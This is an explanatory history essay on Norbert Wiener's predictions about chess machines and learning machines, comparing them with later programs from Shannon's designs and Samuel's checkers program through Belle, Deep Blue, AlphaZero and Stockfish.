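# Norbert Wiener's forecasts about chess-playing and learning machines, and how they turned out

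## The chess machine Wiener described in 1948 and how well he expected it to play

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked during the Second World War on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. After the war he founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Game-playing machines were a side interest that he kept returning to between 1948 and 1964. He described how a machine could play chess, estimated how well it would play, and published his concerns about machines that learn from their own games.

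In computer chess, a *ply* is one move by one player, so looking two moves ahead for both sides means looking at four plies. An *evaluation function* is a formula that turns a position into a number, for instance by counting pieces, with higher numbers better for the machine. *Minimax*, which comes from the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games, is the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome, after the opponent's best replies, is the least bad. A *rating* is a measure of playing strength computed from a player's results. Chess federations use the Elo scale, which predicts that a player rated x points higher than an opponent will score 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400)) of the available game points, or just under 76% for a 200-point lead (Regan, *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*). Players start calling each other masters at about 2200. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and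 colleagues, 1990) puts the average tournament player at around 1500.

### The design

Wiener (1948) ended the eighth chapter of *Cybernetics* with a note on chess-playing machines. For him, the real problem was to build a machine that would offer "interesting opposition" to a player at one of the many levels at which people play. He was not interested in perfect play, based on a complete analysis of the game, because not even the best human brain comes near it. He considered merely legal play trivial, about as hard to mechanise as the interlocking signals of a railway signal tower.

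His machine plays through all its own legal moves and all the opponent's legal replies, for two or three moves ahead. It gives each sequence a value. Checkmating the opponent gets the highest value and being checkmated the lowest, while captures, losses of pieces, checks and other recognisable events get values close to the ones good players would give them. Then it works backwards from the end of each sequence, taking the minimum wherever the opponent chooses and the maximum wherever the machine chooses, and plays the move with the highest resulting value. The designer chooses how far ahead the machine looks.

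In this small example with invented numbers, the machine has three possible moves, and the opponent has three replies to each. Scores are in pawns (a rook is worth five and a queen nine).

| Machine's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: queen takes a defended pawn | +1 | +1 | −8 | −8 |
| B: a quiet move | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| C: offers a pawn | −1 | 0 | +3 | −1 |

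The machine plays B because minimax rejects A, to which one of the replies captures the queen. A player who considered only immediate gains would choose A, which wins a pawn at once.

If the machine searches one more move for each side, the score after a reply becomes the best result it can secure against the opponent's second reply, rather than a direct evaluation of the position. Suppose the machine can now win a rook if the opponent takes the pawn after C, which raises the score for that reply from −1 to +4. Suppose also that the other two replies to C score +2 and +5, and that the scores for A and B stay the same. C's worst case is then +2 at four plies, up from the loss of a pawn at two, so the machine plays C.

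### What it would cost to look ahead

A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so two moves for each side make 30^4 = 810,000 lines of play, and three moves for each side make 30^6 = 729 million. Claude Shannon, the Bell Telephone Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, made this calculation in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the first full technical paper on chess programming. He rounded the three-move figure up to a billion and allowed one microsecond for each evaluation, which he called very optimistic. The machine would still need more than 16 minutes for each move and ten hours for its half of a 40-move game. Perfect play was hopeless because, he estimated, there were 10^120 variations from the opening position.

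The computers of 1950 were far too slow to examine a position in a microsecond. Shannon (1950), in *A Chess-Playing Machine*, an article for general readers, gave their speed as thousands of arithmetic operations a second, and thought they could look ahead at most two moves for each side. Wiener said much the same a few years later. Even two moves looks optimistic. A tournament player has about three minutes per move on average, and examining the 810,000 lines in that time would mean 4,500 lines a second. Generating a move and scoring the result takes far more than one addition, and these machines did only thousands of additions a second. A machine that managed two moves in three minutes would need 900 times as long, or 45 hours, for three.

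Some of this work turned out to be unnecessary. In the table above, once the machine knows that B guarantees 0, it can reject C at that depth after the first reply (−1) and skip the other two. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the value of the best move. Hsu and colleagues estimated that each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38 without pruning and about six with it. Neither Wiener's design nor Shannon's version of it used pruning.

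### The forecast

Wiener expected such a machine to play "a chess not so manifestly bad as to be ridiculous." It would find any checkmate available within two or three moves and avoid any that threatened it within the same distance. He thought it would "probably win over a stupid or careless chess player" and "almost certainly lose to a careful player of any considerable degree of proficiency." In a sentence that people still quote, he said the machine could well be the equal at chess of "the vast majority of the human race." He did not expect it to match Maelzel's automaton, an eighteenth-century chess machine that was really a cabinet with a strong human player inside.

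If Wiener's phrase about the human race is taken literally, as a comparison with everybody alive, he was claiming little and could hardly have been wrong. Most people play little or no chess, and someone who barely knows the rules is easy to beat. Random play is weaker still. Shannon played a few games against a strategy of random legal moves and generally delivered checkmate within four or five moves. A machine that never overlooks a capture within its search depth plays far better than that.

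Wiener's testable claims were that the machine would be stronger than a careless casual player who leaves pieces hanging, but weaker than a careful player with real experience. He gave no numbers, and the modern rating system did not exist yet, but it seems fair to place the top of that range near the average tournament player, at a rating of about 1500. He was forecasting the strength of one design, with a short search and crude values, not of chess machines in general.

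MIT Libraries' *Year 88*, a short notice about *Cybernetics*, quotes the human-race line and says Wiener was right because an IBM computer defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996. (The notice calls the machine Deep Thought, but it was Deep Blue, which won its match against Kasparov in 1997.) Beating Kasparov is a much harder test than the one Wiener set. A win over Kasparov by a machine of Wiener's own design would have refuted him, since he said that it would lose to any careful player of some proficiency.

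Alan Turing, the British mathematician and codebreaker, had made a bolder estimate than Wiener's in his 1945 proposal for an electronic computer. He wrote that a machine could fairly easily play a rather bad game of chess, and that it could probably play very good chess if its makers accepted occasional serious mistakes. He did not base this estimate on a definite design.

### Shannon's better machine

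Shannon was working on the same problem at the same time. His technical paper is dated October 8, 1948, and lists *Cybernetics* among its references. He called Wiener's kind of machine, which examines every variation to a fixed depth and then evaluates, "type A", and thought it would be slow and weak. In his popular article, he wrote that such a machine looking two moves deep would play a poor game by human standards. That sounds harsher than Wiener's forecast, but both can be right, since a game that is poor by the standards of people who study chess may still be better than most people's.

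He proposed several improvements, beginning with the evaluation. Wiener had mentioned captures, checks and "other recognizable situations" without giving any of them a number. Shannon wrote out a formula, which in a slightly shorter notation than his is:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

Each Δ means White's number minus Black's. The letters K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns; D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, all of which are weaknesses; and M is the number of legal moves a side has. The king's weight of 200 makes checkmate outweigh everything else. For example, if White is a pawn ahead but has one more doubled pawn than Black and five fewer legal moves, the formula gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which means the position is even. Shannon offered the formula only as an illustration and called the coefficients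 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates.

There is also a problem with where the search stops. Suppose White captures a queen on the last ply. The formula scores White as nine pawns ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon therefore wanted the machine to keep going along any line that was still unsettled, and he gave a crude test for that: some piece is under attack by a cheaper piece, or has more attackers than defenders, or the opponent has a check available. The machine would always look at least two moves ahead and never more than, say, ten. (Later programmers call this quiescence search.)

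Shannon's biggest change was to have the machine examine only selected lines of play. He cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot, who gave chess masters a position and had them think aloud. In one case the master considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all. A type A machine looking two moves ahead would consider 810,000 lines, many of which any club player would dismiss on sight. Shannon suggested a second formula to score how promising each *move* was, with high marks for checks, captures and attacks. The score a move needed would rise as the search went deeper, so the machine would consider every first move of its own but only the more forceful replies, and would be more selective still after that. He called a machine with selection and quiescence "type B".

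Shannon believed type B would play "a fairly strong game" at roughly human speed and, given equal time, might well beat its designer. He did not think it would play like a master. Masters know hundreds or thousands of standard situations and recognise them at the board, whereas his machine would resemble a beginner who knows some of the principles and can calculate with enormous energy and accuracy. It would also always answer the same position with the same move, so an opponent who had beaten it once could repeat the win forever. To prevent this, he proposed letting it choose at random among moves of nearly equal value and storing a few hundred standard openings.

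### Wiener raises his estimate

Wiener gave a higher estimate of how well the chess machine would play in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his popular sequel to *Cybernetics*, first published in 1950. The wording here comes from the second edition, published in 1954. Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to a 1989 reprint, says that this edition "differs significantly" from the first, although several chapters are essentially unchanged. The new estimate was therefore in print by 1954, and possibly by 1950.

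By this time Wiener described his own machine as capable of "at least a passable game." He thought Shannon's would be considerably better, because it would consider control of the board and how the pieces protect each other, and would look a move or two further ahead when the position was unstable. He was willing to accept "Shannon's conjecture" that it would reach the strength of a high amateur "and even possibly" that of a master. He expected it to play stiff, dull chess but take far fewer risks than a human player.

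Shannon's technical paper contains no such conjecture. It aims for a skilful game, "perhaps comparable to that of a good human player". A good human player might pass for a high amateur, but nothing in the paper comes close to promising master-level play. Judging by the paper alone, Wiener added the master level himself, though he gave no reference and may have heard something bolder from Shannon in conversation.

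Wiener also simplified the machine. In his account, it still plays out every possibility for two moves and then a little further where necessary, but it lacks the selective search that Shannon counted on for both speed and strength. Wiener was not convinced that a machine could extend even the remaining search very far at the speeds of the day without running out of time. So the estimate is best read as a claim about how well the machine would play if it could finish its calculations.

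### What the early programs did

The first results were modest. UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a set of course notes, records that Turing worked a selective program by hand in the early 1950s and that it played aimlessly and lost to a weak player. The program closest to Wiener's design ran on MANIAC I, a computer at Los Alamos. It searched every line to four plies, as Wiener had proposed, but on a reduced six-by-six board, and the search took 12 minutes. It beat weak players, which is roughly the win over "a stupid or careless chess player" that Wiener had predicted, though in a smaller game.

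Alex Bernstein's 1958 program for the IBM 704 played on the full board. It also looked four plies ahead in eight minutes, but only along selected lines. It had little choice but to be selective, because at 42 kHz, the speed given in UC Irvine's course notes, the 704 would have had only about 25 clock cycles per line to search all 810,000 lines in that time. The notes describe its play as that of a "passable amateur", which fits Wiener's band, although this is a teacher's informal description and not a measured rating.

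In the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener reported that existing machines played "a very fair amateur chess" but not at master level. This slightly overstated their ability. According to Hsu and colleagues, the first program to play as well as average tournament players was MacHack-6, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT and entered in tournaments in 1967. The timeline in *Chess and Informatics* also puts the first programs that could beat club-level players in the 1960s. By then a machine was certainly a better player than the vast majority of the human race, however that phrase is read.

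Wiener was forecasting the strength of a full search to four or six plies on an ordinary board, which none of these programs isolates. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs came much closer to measuring it when he had Belle, a special-purpose chess machine, play against copies of itself that searched one ply more or less. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version. By the rating formula, those scores correspond to gaps of about 240 and 170 rating points. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, gives an average of 246 rating points per ply for Thompson's 1982 experiment, which covered depths from three to eight plies, and 217 for a larger one that Thompson ran with Joe Condon in 1983, which covered depths from four to nine.

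Those gains can be roughly converted to ratings. Hsu and colleagues report that Belle passed 2200 in 1983, and Thompson later recalled that it was searching eight full plies at the time. Subtracting 217 to 246 points for each ply below eight gives roughly 1200 to 1350 for a four-ply search, 1450 to 1550 for five plies and 1700 to 1770 for six.

These numbers are uncertain. Heinz points out that 20 games per match are far too few to establish differences of this kind, and he thought at least 1,000 were necessary to settle whether the gains shrink with depth. He also notes that nobody knows how well rating gaps between copies of one program carry over to other opponents. Belle had a better evaluation than anything Wiener described, and programs of its type searched on through captures until the position settled. A machine built only to the 1948 design would have played worse at the same depth.

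Still, only very large errors would undermine the comparison with Wiener's first forecast. Searching two moves for each side, his machine would be rated about 1300 at best. It would beat careless casual players but lose most of its games to an average tournament player, who could expect to score about three quarters of the points. This is close to his forecast. He may have been too cautious about a search of three moves for each side, since a rating of 1700 is better than the average tournament player's. But that figure includes Belle's refinements, and no computer of the time could have searched three moves for each side fast enough for a playable game.

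Wiener's 1954 estimate was much less accurate. The machine he described then, which would search two moves in full and then continue until the position settled, is quite close to the four-ply version of Belle. That version was about 900 points short of a master, and under the Elo formula a player that far behind scores about one point in every 180 games. Belle needed eight plies to reach master level. At that depth, with 30 moves at every turn and no pruning, Wiener's design would have to examine 656 billion lines of play to choose a single move.

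## Machines that learn from their games

Wiener's 1948 machine would have played its thousandth game the same way as its first. Its designer set its *weights*, the numbers that determine how much each feature counts in the evaluation function, and they never changed. Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) that such a machine had a rigid "chess personality." People who play chess by post know their opponents only through their moves, but they soon learn whether an opponent is hasty or careful and which tricks he falls for. A trick that worked once against a machine with fixed weights would always work.

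His remedy was to have the machine stop playing from time to time and review its record of past games. It would look for the weights that best matched the games won, as opposed to those lost or drawn, and then resume play with them. This is what he meant by a *learning machine*, one that changes its own weights or policy based on past games. Since the record includes the opponent's successes, the machine would also pick up some of the opponent's style.

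Wiener's example has three features: command of squares, mobility and number of pieces. Their weights might be 10:3:2 or 9:4:4. Suppose that one move gains a unit of command, while another gains two units of mobility and one piece. With weights of 10:3:2, the moves score 10 and 8, so the machine plays the first. With 9:4:4, they score 9 and 12, so it plays the second, and an opponent can no longer rely on its old choice.

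Wiener had used the same two-level arrangement in his wartime work on aircraft. A simple formula predicted the next moments of a flight from the last few, and statistics from many earlier flights determined the formula. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener added a third level for chess. At this level, the player judges how much of the past is still relevant, because old games become less useful as chess theory develops.

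Shannon had published the idea of resetting the weights before Wiener did. He called the inability to learn from mistakes the chief weakness of his own design, and he suggested a higher-level program that would try small changes to the terms and coefficients and keep the ones that won the most games. But he did not think any method he knew of was very practical.

A rough calculation shows why. By the Elo formula, a change that makes the machine 10 rating points stronger would give it a score of 51.4% against the old version. Telling that apart from luck takes about 4,800 games (using two standard errors and ignoring draws). At three minutes a move and 40 moves a side, each game lasts four hours, so testing this one change would take more than two years of continuous play.

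### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who worked on machine learning in his spare time, chose checkers (draughts) over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on the learning. He had a checkers program running in 1952 and one that learned in 1955, which he demonstrated on television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported on two learning methods that he ran on an IBM 704.

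The underlying program was close to Shannon's design. It normally looked at least three plies ahead, followed captures further until the position settled, and chose its move by minimax, usually in about 30 seconds.

In Samuel's first method, the program saved each position in which it had to choose a move, along with the score it had obtained by looking ahead three plies. If a later three-ply search ended at that position, the stored score already covered three more plies, so the search was in effect six plies deep. The program could save that result too, and search deeper still the next time.

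With two kings against one, nearly every move keeps the win, so a program that scored all winning positions equally could move back and forth forever. Samuel therefore reduced the size of each score slightly for every ply it was passed back through, which made the program favour quick wins and slow losses. He also had it delete positions it rarely used. After it had collected about 53,000 positions, it played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to play the middle game much better.

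Samuel's second method, which he called generalization, stored only weights. The evaluation function was a weighted sum of 16 features, which the program selected from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied, plus a term for being ahead in pieces. Samuel fixed this term himself because it defined the task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play better and better giveaway checkers. In 1954 Wiener had similarly warned that, unless the designer built in the rules of chess as fixed constraints, a learning machine might turn without notice into a machine for doing something else.

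The program learned by *self-play*, competing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during a game, while Beta kept the same weights throughout. At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had saved for its previous position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the features that had counted in favour of the position deserved more weight and those that had counted against it deserved less.

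For each feature, the program kept a running correlation C between the sign of the feature's contribution and the direction of the correction:

new C = C + (s − C)/N

Here s is +1 if the two signs agree and −1 if they disagree. N starts at 16, so that early moves do not cause wild swings, and grows with the number of moves to a maximum of 256. When N is 16, a C of 0.20 rises to 0.25 after an agreement and falls to 0.125 after a disagreement. The feature with the strongest correlation received the largest weight, and the others received weights in proportion, rounded to powers of two. A feature that repeatedly had the weakest correlation went to the back of the reserve list, and a new one took its place.

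When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. After Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way of getting out of a dead end where no small change would help. Alpha learned something from nearly every move, so it did not need thousands of finished games to find out whether a change was an improvement.

### What the checkers program achieved

In the first seven games of the first series, Alpha played extremely badly. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable", and by game 28 it seemed to be a better-than-average player. But its progress was erratic. Alpha won 16 games and lost 12, including five of the last seven, and at least 20 different features held the top weight at some point.

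Samuel made several repairs and ran a second series. Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost four and drew six, and the weights were much steadier. For part of the series, a programming error kept Beta from taking over Alpha's weights, which probably made Alpha's results look better than they should have. After those 28 games, the program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

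Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to play better checkers than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Wiener gave the figure as 10 to 20 hours. Both figures are plausible. Samuel's games averaged 68 moves, so at 30 seconds a move, a game took 34 minutes and a series of 28 games took about 16 hours. In 8 to 10 hours the program could play 14 to 18 games, and the amateurs began to find it tricky after roughly that many.

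Wiener recorded that Samuel, who wrote the program, was no checkers expert and was able to beat it again after a little more instruction and practice. Wiener still thought the program might begin to approach master level if its endgame improved. This was too optimistic. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that a much stronger version still could not outplay the masters.

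### How far off a learning chess machine was

In 1954 Wiener wrote that the time was "not yet ripe" for a chess machine that learned, but that it was probably not very far in the future. He imagined a machine that would store on tape every game it had played and search them for "something apropos" to the current position. Samuel had a learning program for checkers within about a year. In 1960 Wiener wrote that learning machines already played fair amateur chess, but he seems to have confused two kinds of program, since the 1950s chess programs that played near that level used weights their programmers had chosen. He was more careful in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, where he said that chess would follow checkers, "but it's a much bigger job."

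Learning from games took decades to develop. Samuel's 1967 program learned checkers from the recorded games of masters by adjusting its evaluation until it ranked the masters' moves above the alternatives. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, Thomas Nitsche was the first to describe this method for chess, in 1982. In 1988, the makers of Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, used a version of it with 868 grandmaster games. The method was not yet clearly better than human judgement. When Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried Deep Thought's approach on the checkers program Chinook in 1990, the resulting weights were not as good as the ones they had chosen by hand.

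Deep Blue was hardly a learning machine. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute its success partly to a complex evaluation function and its use of a database of grandmaster games. The evaluation function had about 8,000 features, and people set most of the weights by hand. The use of the database comes closer to Wiener's idea of 1954. When Deep Blue ran out of prepared openings, it could still favour moves that had done well in the database, although the games were other players', not its own.

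Wiener's later proposal, to fit the weights to the results of games, became common among chess programmers in the 2010s. Peter Österlund popularised one simple method in 2014 with his program Texel. It takes a large number of positions from finished games and adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

(R − p)², where p = 1/(1 + 10^(−kq/400))

R is the result for White (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), q is the program's evaluation in hundredths of a pawn, and k is a scaling constant. With k = 1, an advantage of one pawn gives p = 0.64. The error is then 0.13 if White won and 0.41 if White lost, so weights that keep rating lost positions highly produce large errors. Shannon's objection no longer applies, because the same games can test any set of weights.

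Even then, people still supplied the features. Samuel had wanted his program to invent its own, and in 1967 he thought this was as far off as it had been in 1959. Neural networks eventually did this. They are formulas with a very large number of adjustable weights, and training determines what their intermediate quantities stand for. AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in 2017, learned its entire evaluation this way. Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, added a small neural network in 2020 and dropped its handwritten evaluation altogether in 2024.

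Wiener's forecast came true almost at once for checkers, but for chess "not very far" meant nearly 30 years to the first serious attempts and more than 60 until learning produced the best evaluations. Developers train today's engines before release and then keep the weights fixed, so unlike Wiener's machine, the engines don't learn from the games they lose afterward. By his definition they are rigid players again, though much stronger ones, and his warning about tricks still holds. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, by repeating a strategy that another program had found.

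### Which opponents teach best

Wiener thought the best way to make a master machine would probably be to play it against "a wide variety of good chess players." A bad choice of opponents might more or less ruin it, as the wrong riders ruin a horse.

Wiener was right that bad opponents cause trouble. Samuel found in his first series that bad play by the opponent frequently misled the program. If the opponent blunders, Alpha's score jumps, and Alpha raises its estimate of the earlier position by giving more weight to features that had nothing to do with the jump. Samuel's solution was to adjust fewer weights when the score rose than when it fell, since a fall was more likely to result from the program's own errors. KnightCap, a chess program from the late 1990s that learned in a similar way, ignored such rises unless it had predicted the opponent's move.

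The damage done by weak opponents was therefore reversible. AlphaZero started with random weights and played only against itself, so its first opponent was very weak. It recovered because its opponent improved whenever it did.

For a long time the evidence also supported Wiener's view on good opponents. Using masters' games, Samuel could process 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in actual play, and could give his program good positions from the beginning. KnightCap started with little more than the values of the pieces and played anyone who challenged it on an internet chess server. Its rating there rose from 1650 to 2150 in 308 games. Its makers attributed much of this gain to the variety of opponents, and had found self-play less effective.

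AlphaZero showed that human opponents were unnecessary. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess and no human games. Its network takes a position and produces two things: an estimate v of the final result, and a probability p for each legal move. During training it chose its moves by searching ahead with the help of the network, and afterwards the training process adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

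where z is the actual result (+1, 0 or −1) and π is the share of the search that went to each move. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.) The first part teaches the network to predict who will win. The second teaches it to suggest at a glance the moves that the search took longer to find, which makes the next search better. Samuel had been after something similar when he tried to make the score of a position look like the score he got from searching further.

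AlphaZero's main training run for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. No group of masters could have supplied that many. Played one at a time, at four hours each, they would take 20,000 years. Wiener's advice made sense for a machine that would have only hundreds of games to learn from and would need to learn as much as possible from each. He was also right about variety, although a program can produce that itself. AlphaZero added random noise to its choice of moves so that it would not keep playing the same game.

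### Learning by stages

Wiener thought chess was harder to learn than checkers mainly because it changes more during a game. At the start the pieces are in each other's way and the main task is to bring them out, while at the end the board is nearly empty. Checkers changes less, but Wiener thought the program played endings clumsily because it used the same strategy throughout. In 1961 he concluded that the learning would have to be divided into separate stages, and that "only then" could one hope for a learning machine that played master chess. Shannon had also wanted different programs for the opening, middle game and endgame, though he was not talking about learning.

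Samuel tested the idea on checkers. He divided the game into three phases, and later six, by the number of pieces left, and had the program learn separate weights for each. Its play improved only somewhat, and he saw little to gain from more than six phases, but the weights changed a good deal from phase to phase. The weight for guarding the back row rose from 0.33 in the first phase to 0.81 in the fifth.

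Chess programmers came to do much the same. Many engines of the 2000s and 2010s had two weights for each feature, one for the middle game and one for the endgame, and blended the resulting scores M and E as pieces came off the board:

score = [tM + (24 − t)E]/24

The number t is 24 when all the pieces are present and 0 when only kings and pawns are left. Suppose a king in the centre lowers the score by 40 hundredths of a pawn in the middle game, where it is in danger, and raises it by 20 in the endgame, where it is useful. Halfway between, at t = 12, it lowers the score by 10. The blending avoids a sudden jump in the score when a single exchange takes the game from one stage to the next.

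AlphaZero is a counterexample to Wiener's "only then". It played far beyond master level using one network, with one set of weights, from the first move to the last. Deep Blue doesn't bear on the claim, because Wiener was talking about machines that learn. His argument holds for a weighted sum, in which a central king counts the same whatever else is on the board. A neural network can make the value of the king's position depend on whether the queens are still there, so nobody has to specify where the endgame begins.

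Dividing the game into stages can still help. Stockfish's network has a large shared part that processes every position, followed by eight small alternative parts with their own weights. The engine picks one of the eight by counting the pieces on the board, the same measure Samuel used to divide checkers in 1967.

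## When machines would reach master level, and whether people would keep playing

Wiener never gave his own date for master-level chess, and the dates in his writings came from friends. In the lecture of December 27, 1959 that became his *Science* article, he reported that some friends who worked on game-playing machines expected one to play master chess in 10 to 25 years. He said he was no chess expert and would not make such predictions "on my own initiative." In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated August 30, 1963, he wrote that friends who played chess reasonably well generally gave the same range. These friends also thought that people would lose interest in chess once machines reached that level. Wiener neither agreed nor disagreed, and went on to discuss other games.

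The friends' window ran from the end of 1969 to the end of 1984 if counted from the lecture, and from August 1973 to August 1988 if counted from the preface. The range of 10 to 25 years had not changed in the almost four years between the two, which is a little suspicious, because a forecast that keeps restarting from the present can never be proved wrong. But the two windows overlap for more than 11 years, and a machine that reached master level in that period would satisfy both.

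### A champion within ten years

The friends were cautious for their time. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the artificial intelligence pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon had delivered the paper as a banquet address in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. They had little evidence for the prediction. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) mention one computer that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several that knew "the rudiments of chess." Even so, Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a philosopher's attack on the field, reports that a Russian cyberneticist called the ten-year estimate conservative.

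Shannon also appears to have been more optimistic in conversation than in print. Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported in 1950 that he thought a machine could beat all but the greatest chess masters. This makes it more likely that Shannon did make the "conjecture" Wiener credited to him.

| Forecast | Made | Target | Due | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | November 1957 | World champion | By November 1967 | May 1997 |
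| Friends, in Wiener's lecture | December 1959 | Master chess | 1969–1984 | 1983 |
| Friends, in Wiener's book | August 1963 | Master class | 1973–1988 | 1983 |

When Simon and Newell's ten years ended, the best program, MacHack-6, played about as well as an average tournament player. Tigran Petrosian, the world champion, was rated roughly 1,150 points higher. By the Elo formula, a player that far behind scores about one point in 750 games. Comparing Simon and Newell with Wiener's friends is not quite fair, because a champion is much stronger than a master. But even if Simon and Newell had predicted only a master-level program, they would have been wrong by some 16 years.

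*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported that Simon still thought the forecast was justified with three years to go. In 1998 a philosopher wrote to ask him for the reference. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions in the address "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That description is generous for chess, since the predicted event did happen but took four times as long as he had said.

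### How good the machines were when Wiener wrote

In his 1959 lecture, Wiener said that chess machines could "most certainly" play a respectable amateur game. By 1963 he was calling them "comparatively poor things." He wrote that at their best they played a competent amateur game, and that they very seldom did so.

His later description is much closer to the truth. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written their own chess program, which the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's says took more than an hour per move. Dreyfus recounts that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. Its makers later judged that their program, the Los Alamos program and Bernstein's all played at about the same mediocre level. Samuel told Burck in 1964 that no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice. He blamed the complexity of chess and said nobody had devoted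 enough time or thought to it.

Wiener made a bolder claim in his essay "The Brain and the Machine," presented at a New York University symposium in 1959. He said existing chess machines would answer the moves of a master game with the moves the textbooks recommend, up to some point in the middle game. Dreyfus cited this as an example of "scientific mythology." Newell, Shaw and Simon had described their unfinished program as "good in the opening," and Dreyfus thought statements like this had encouraged Wiener to claim more than any program could do.

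Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, defended the field in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that Dreyfus had left out Wiener's next sentence, in which Wiener said of the machines that "when they go wrong they will go very wrong and commit absurdities." Papert added that Wiener meant chess programs were weak compared with checkers programs, which Wiener described as already better than a master until the endgame.

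Papert was right about the quotation. A reader of Dreyfus would think that Wiener believed machines could hold their own against masters, and the missing sentence shows that he didn't. But Wiener's claim is doubtful even with that sentence restored. A program might play several textbook moves in a row at the start of a game, but nothing known about the programs of 1959 suggests that they could keep this up into the middle game against a master. The context Papert supplied also makes Wiener look worse, because his claim about checkers was further from the truth than his claim about chess. Samuel wrote in 1967 that the version of his program that learned weights had been surprisingly good in the middle game but bad in the opening and the endgame. Even after years of improvements, the program lost to masters.

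Papert also convincingly defended Simon, whom Dreyfus had accused of keeping quiet about his program's failures and then publishing a 1962 article that made the championship seem close. Papert replied that the article was about rules that help people find checkmating combinations, not about a computer program. Simon had also co-written the "mediocre" verdict, which appeared only four months after the article and which Dreyfus himself quoted.

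The two men disagreed more deeply about whether chess would follow checkers at all. Dreyfus put the games in different classes of activity. He thought checkers was simple enough for a computer to calculate, but real progress in chess would require a different kind of machine, more like the brain. Papert thought the difference was a matter of degree. He took 30 as a plausible number of legal moves in a chess position and seven in checkers. On those figures, a four-ply search in chess (30^4 = 810,000 lines of play) takes about as much computation as a seven-ply search in checkers (7^7 = 823,543). So a chess program can search a little over half as deep for the same work, and a faster computer can make up the difference.

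Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess." Papert then arranged for him to play MacHack, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting what later ones would do. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but his argument that digital computers were close to their limit was wrong. Chess programs on digital computers reached master level and later championship level, largely by searching deeper.

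### Chess reaches master level

At the start of the earlier window, machines were still far from master level. Darrach (1970) wrote in a magazine article that MacHack could "outplay some gifted amateurs." In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish player who soon became an international master, bet several computer scientists that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the leading program, 3½ to 1½.

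Belle became a US master in 1983, with a rating of about 2250. This was some 24 years after Wiener's lecture, near the end of the first window, and 20 years after his preface, about two thirds of the way through the second. By the US Chess Federation's definition of "master", Wiener's friends were right.

The friends may have had a higher standard in mind, since Wiener did not define "master". In November 1988 Deep Thought, rated about 2550, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament. It beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. If the standard is beating a grandmaster, the friends missed the later window by three months and the earlier one by four years. This is still good for a forecast made when a ten-year-old could beat a leading program.

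Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Six games are too few to show which was the stronger player. Later matches left no doubt that machines were stronger than top human players. In 2005 a machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten, by 5½ to ½.

Today, Stockfish on an ordinary computer is rated at about 3600 on the main lists for chess engines. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the engines get their ratings by playing each other. If they were, a gap of about 700 points would mean that Carlsen at his peak could expect to score less than two points in 100 games against Stockfish.

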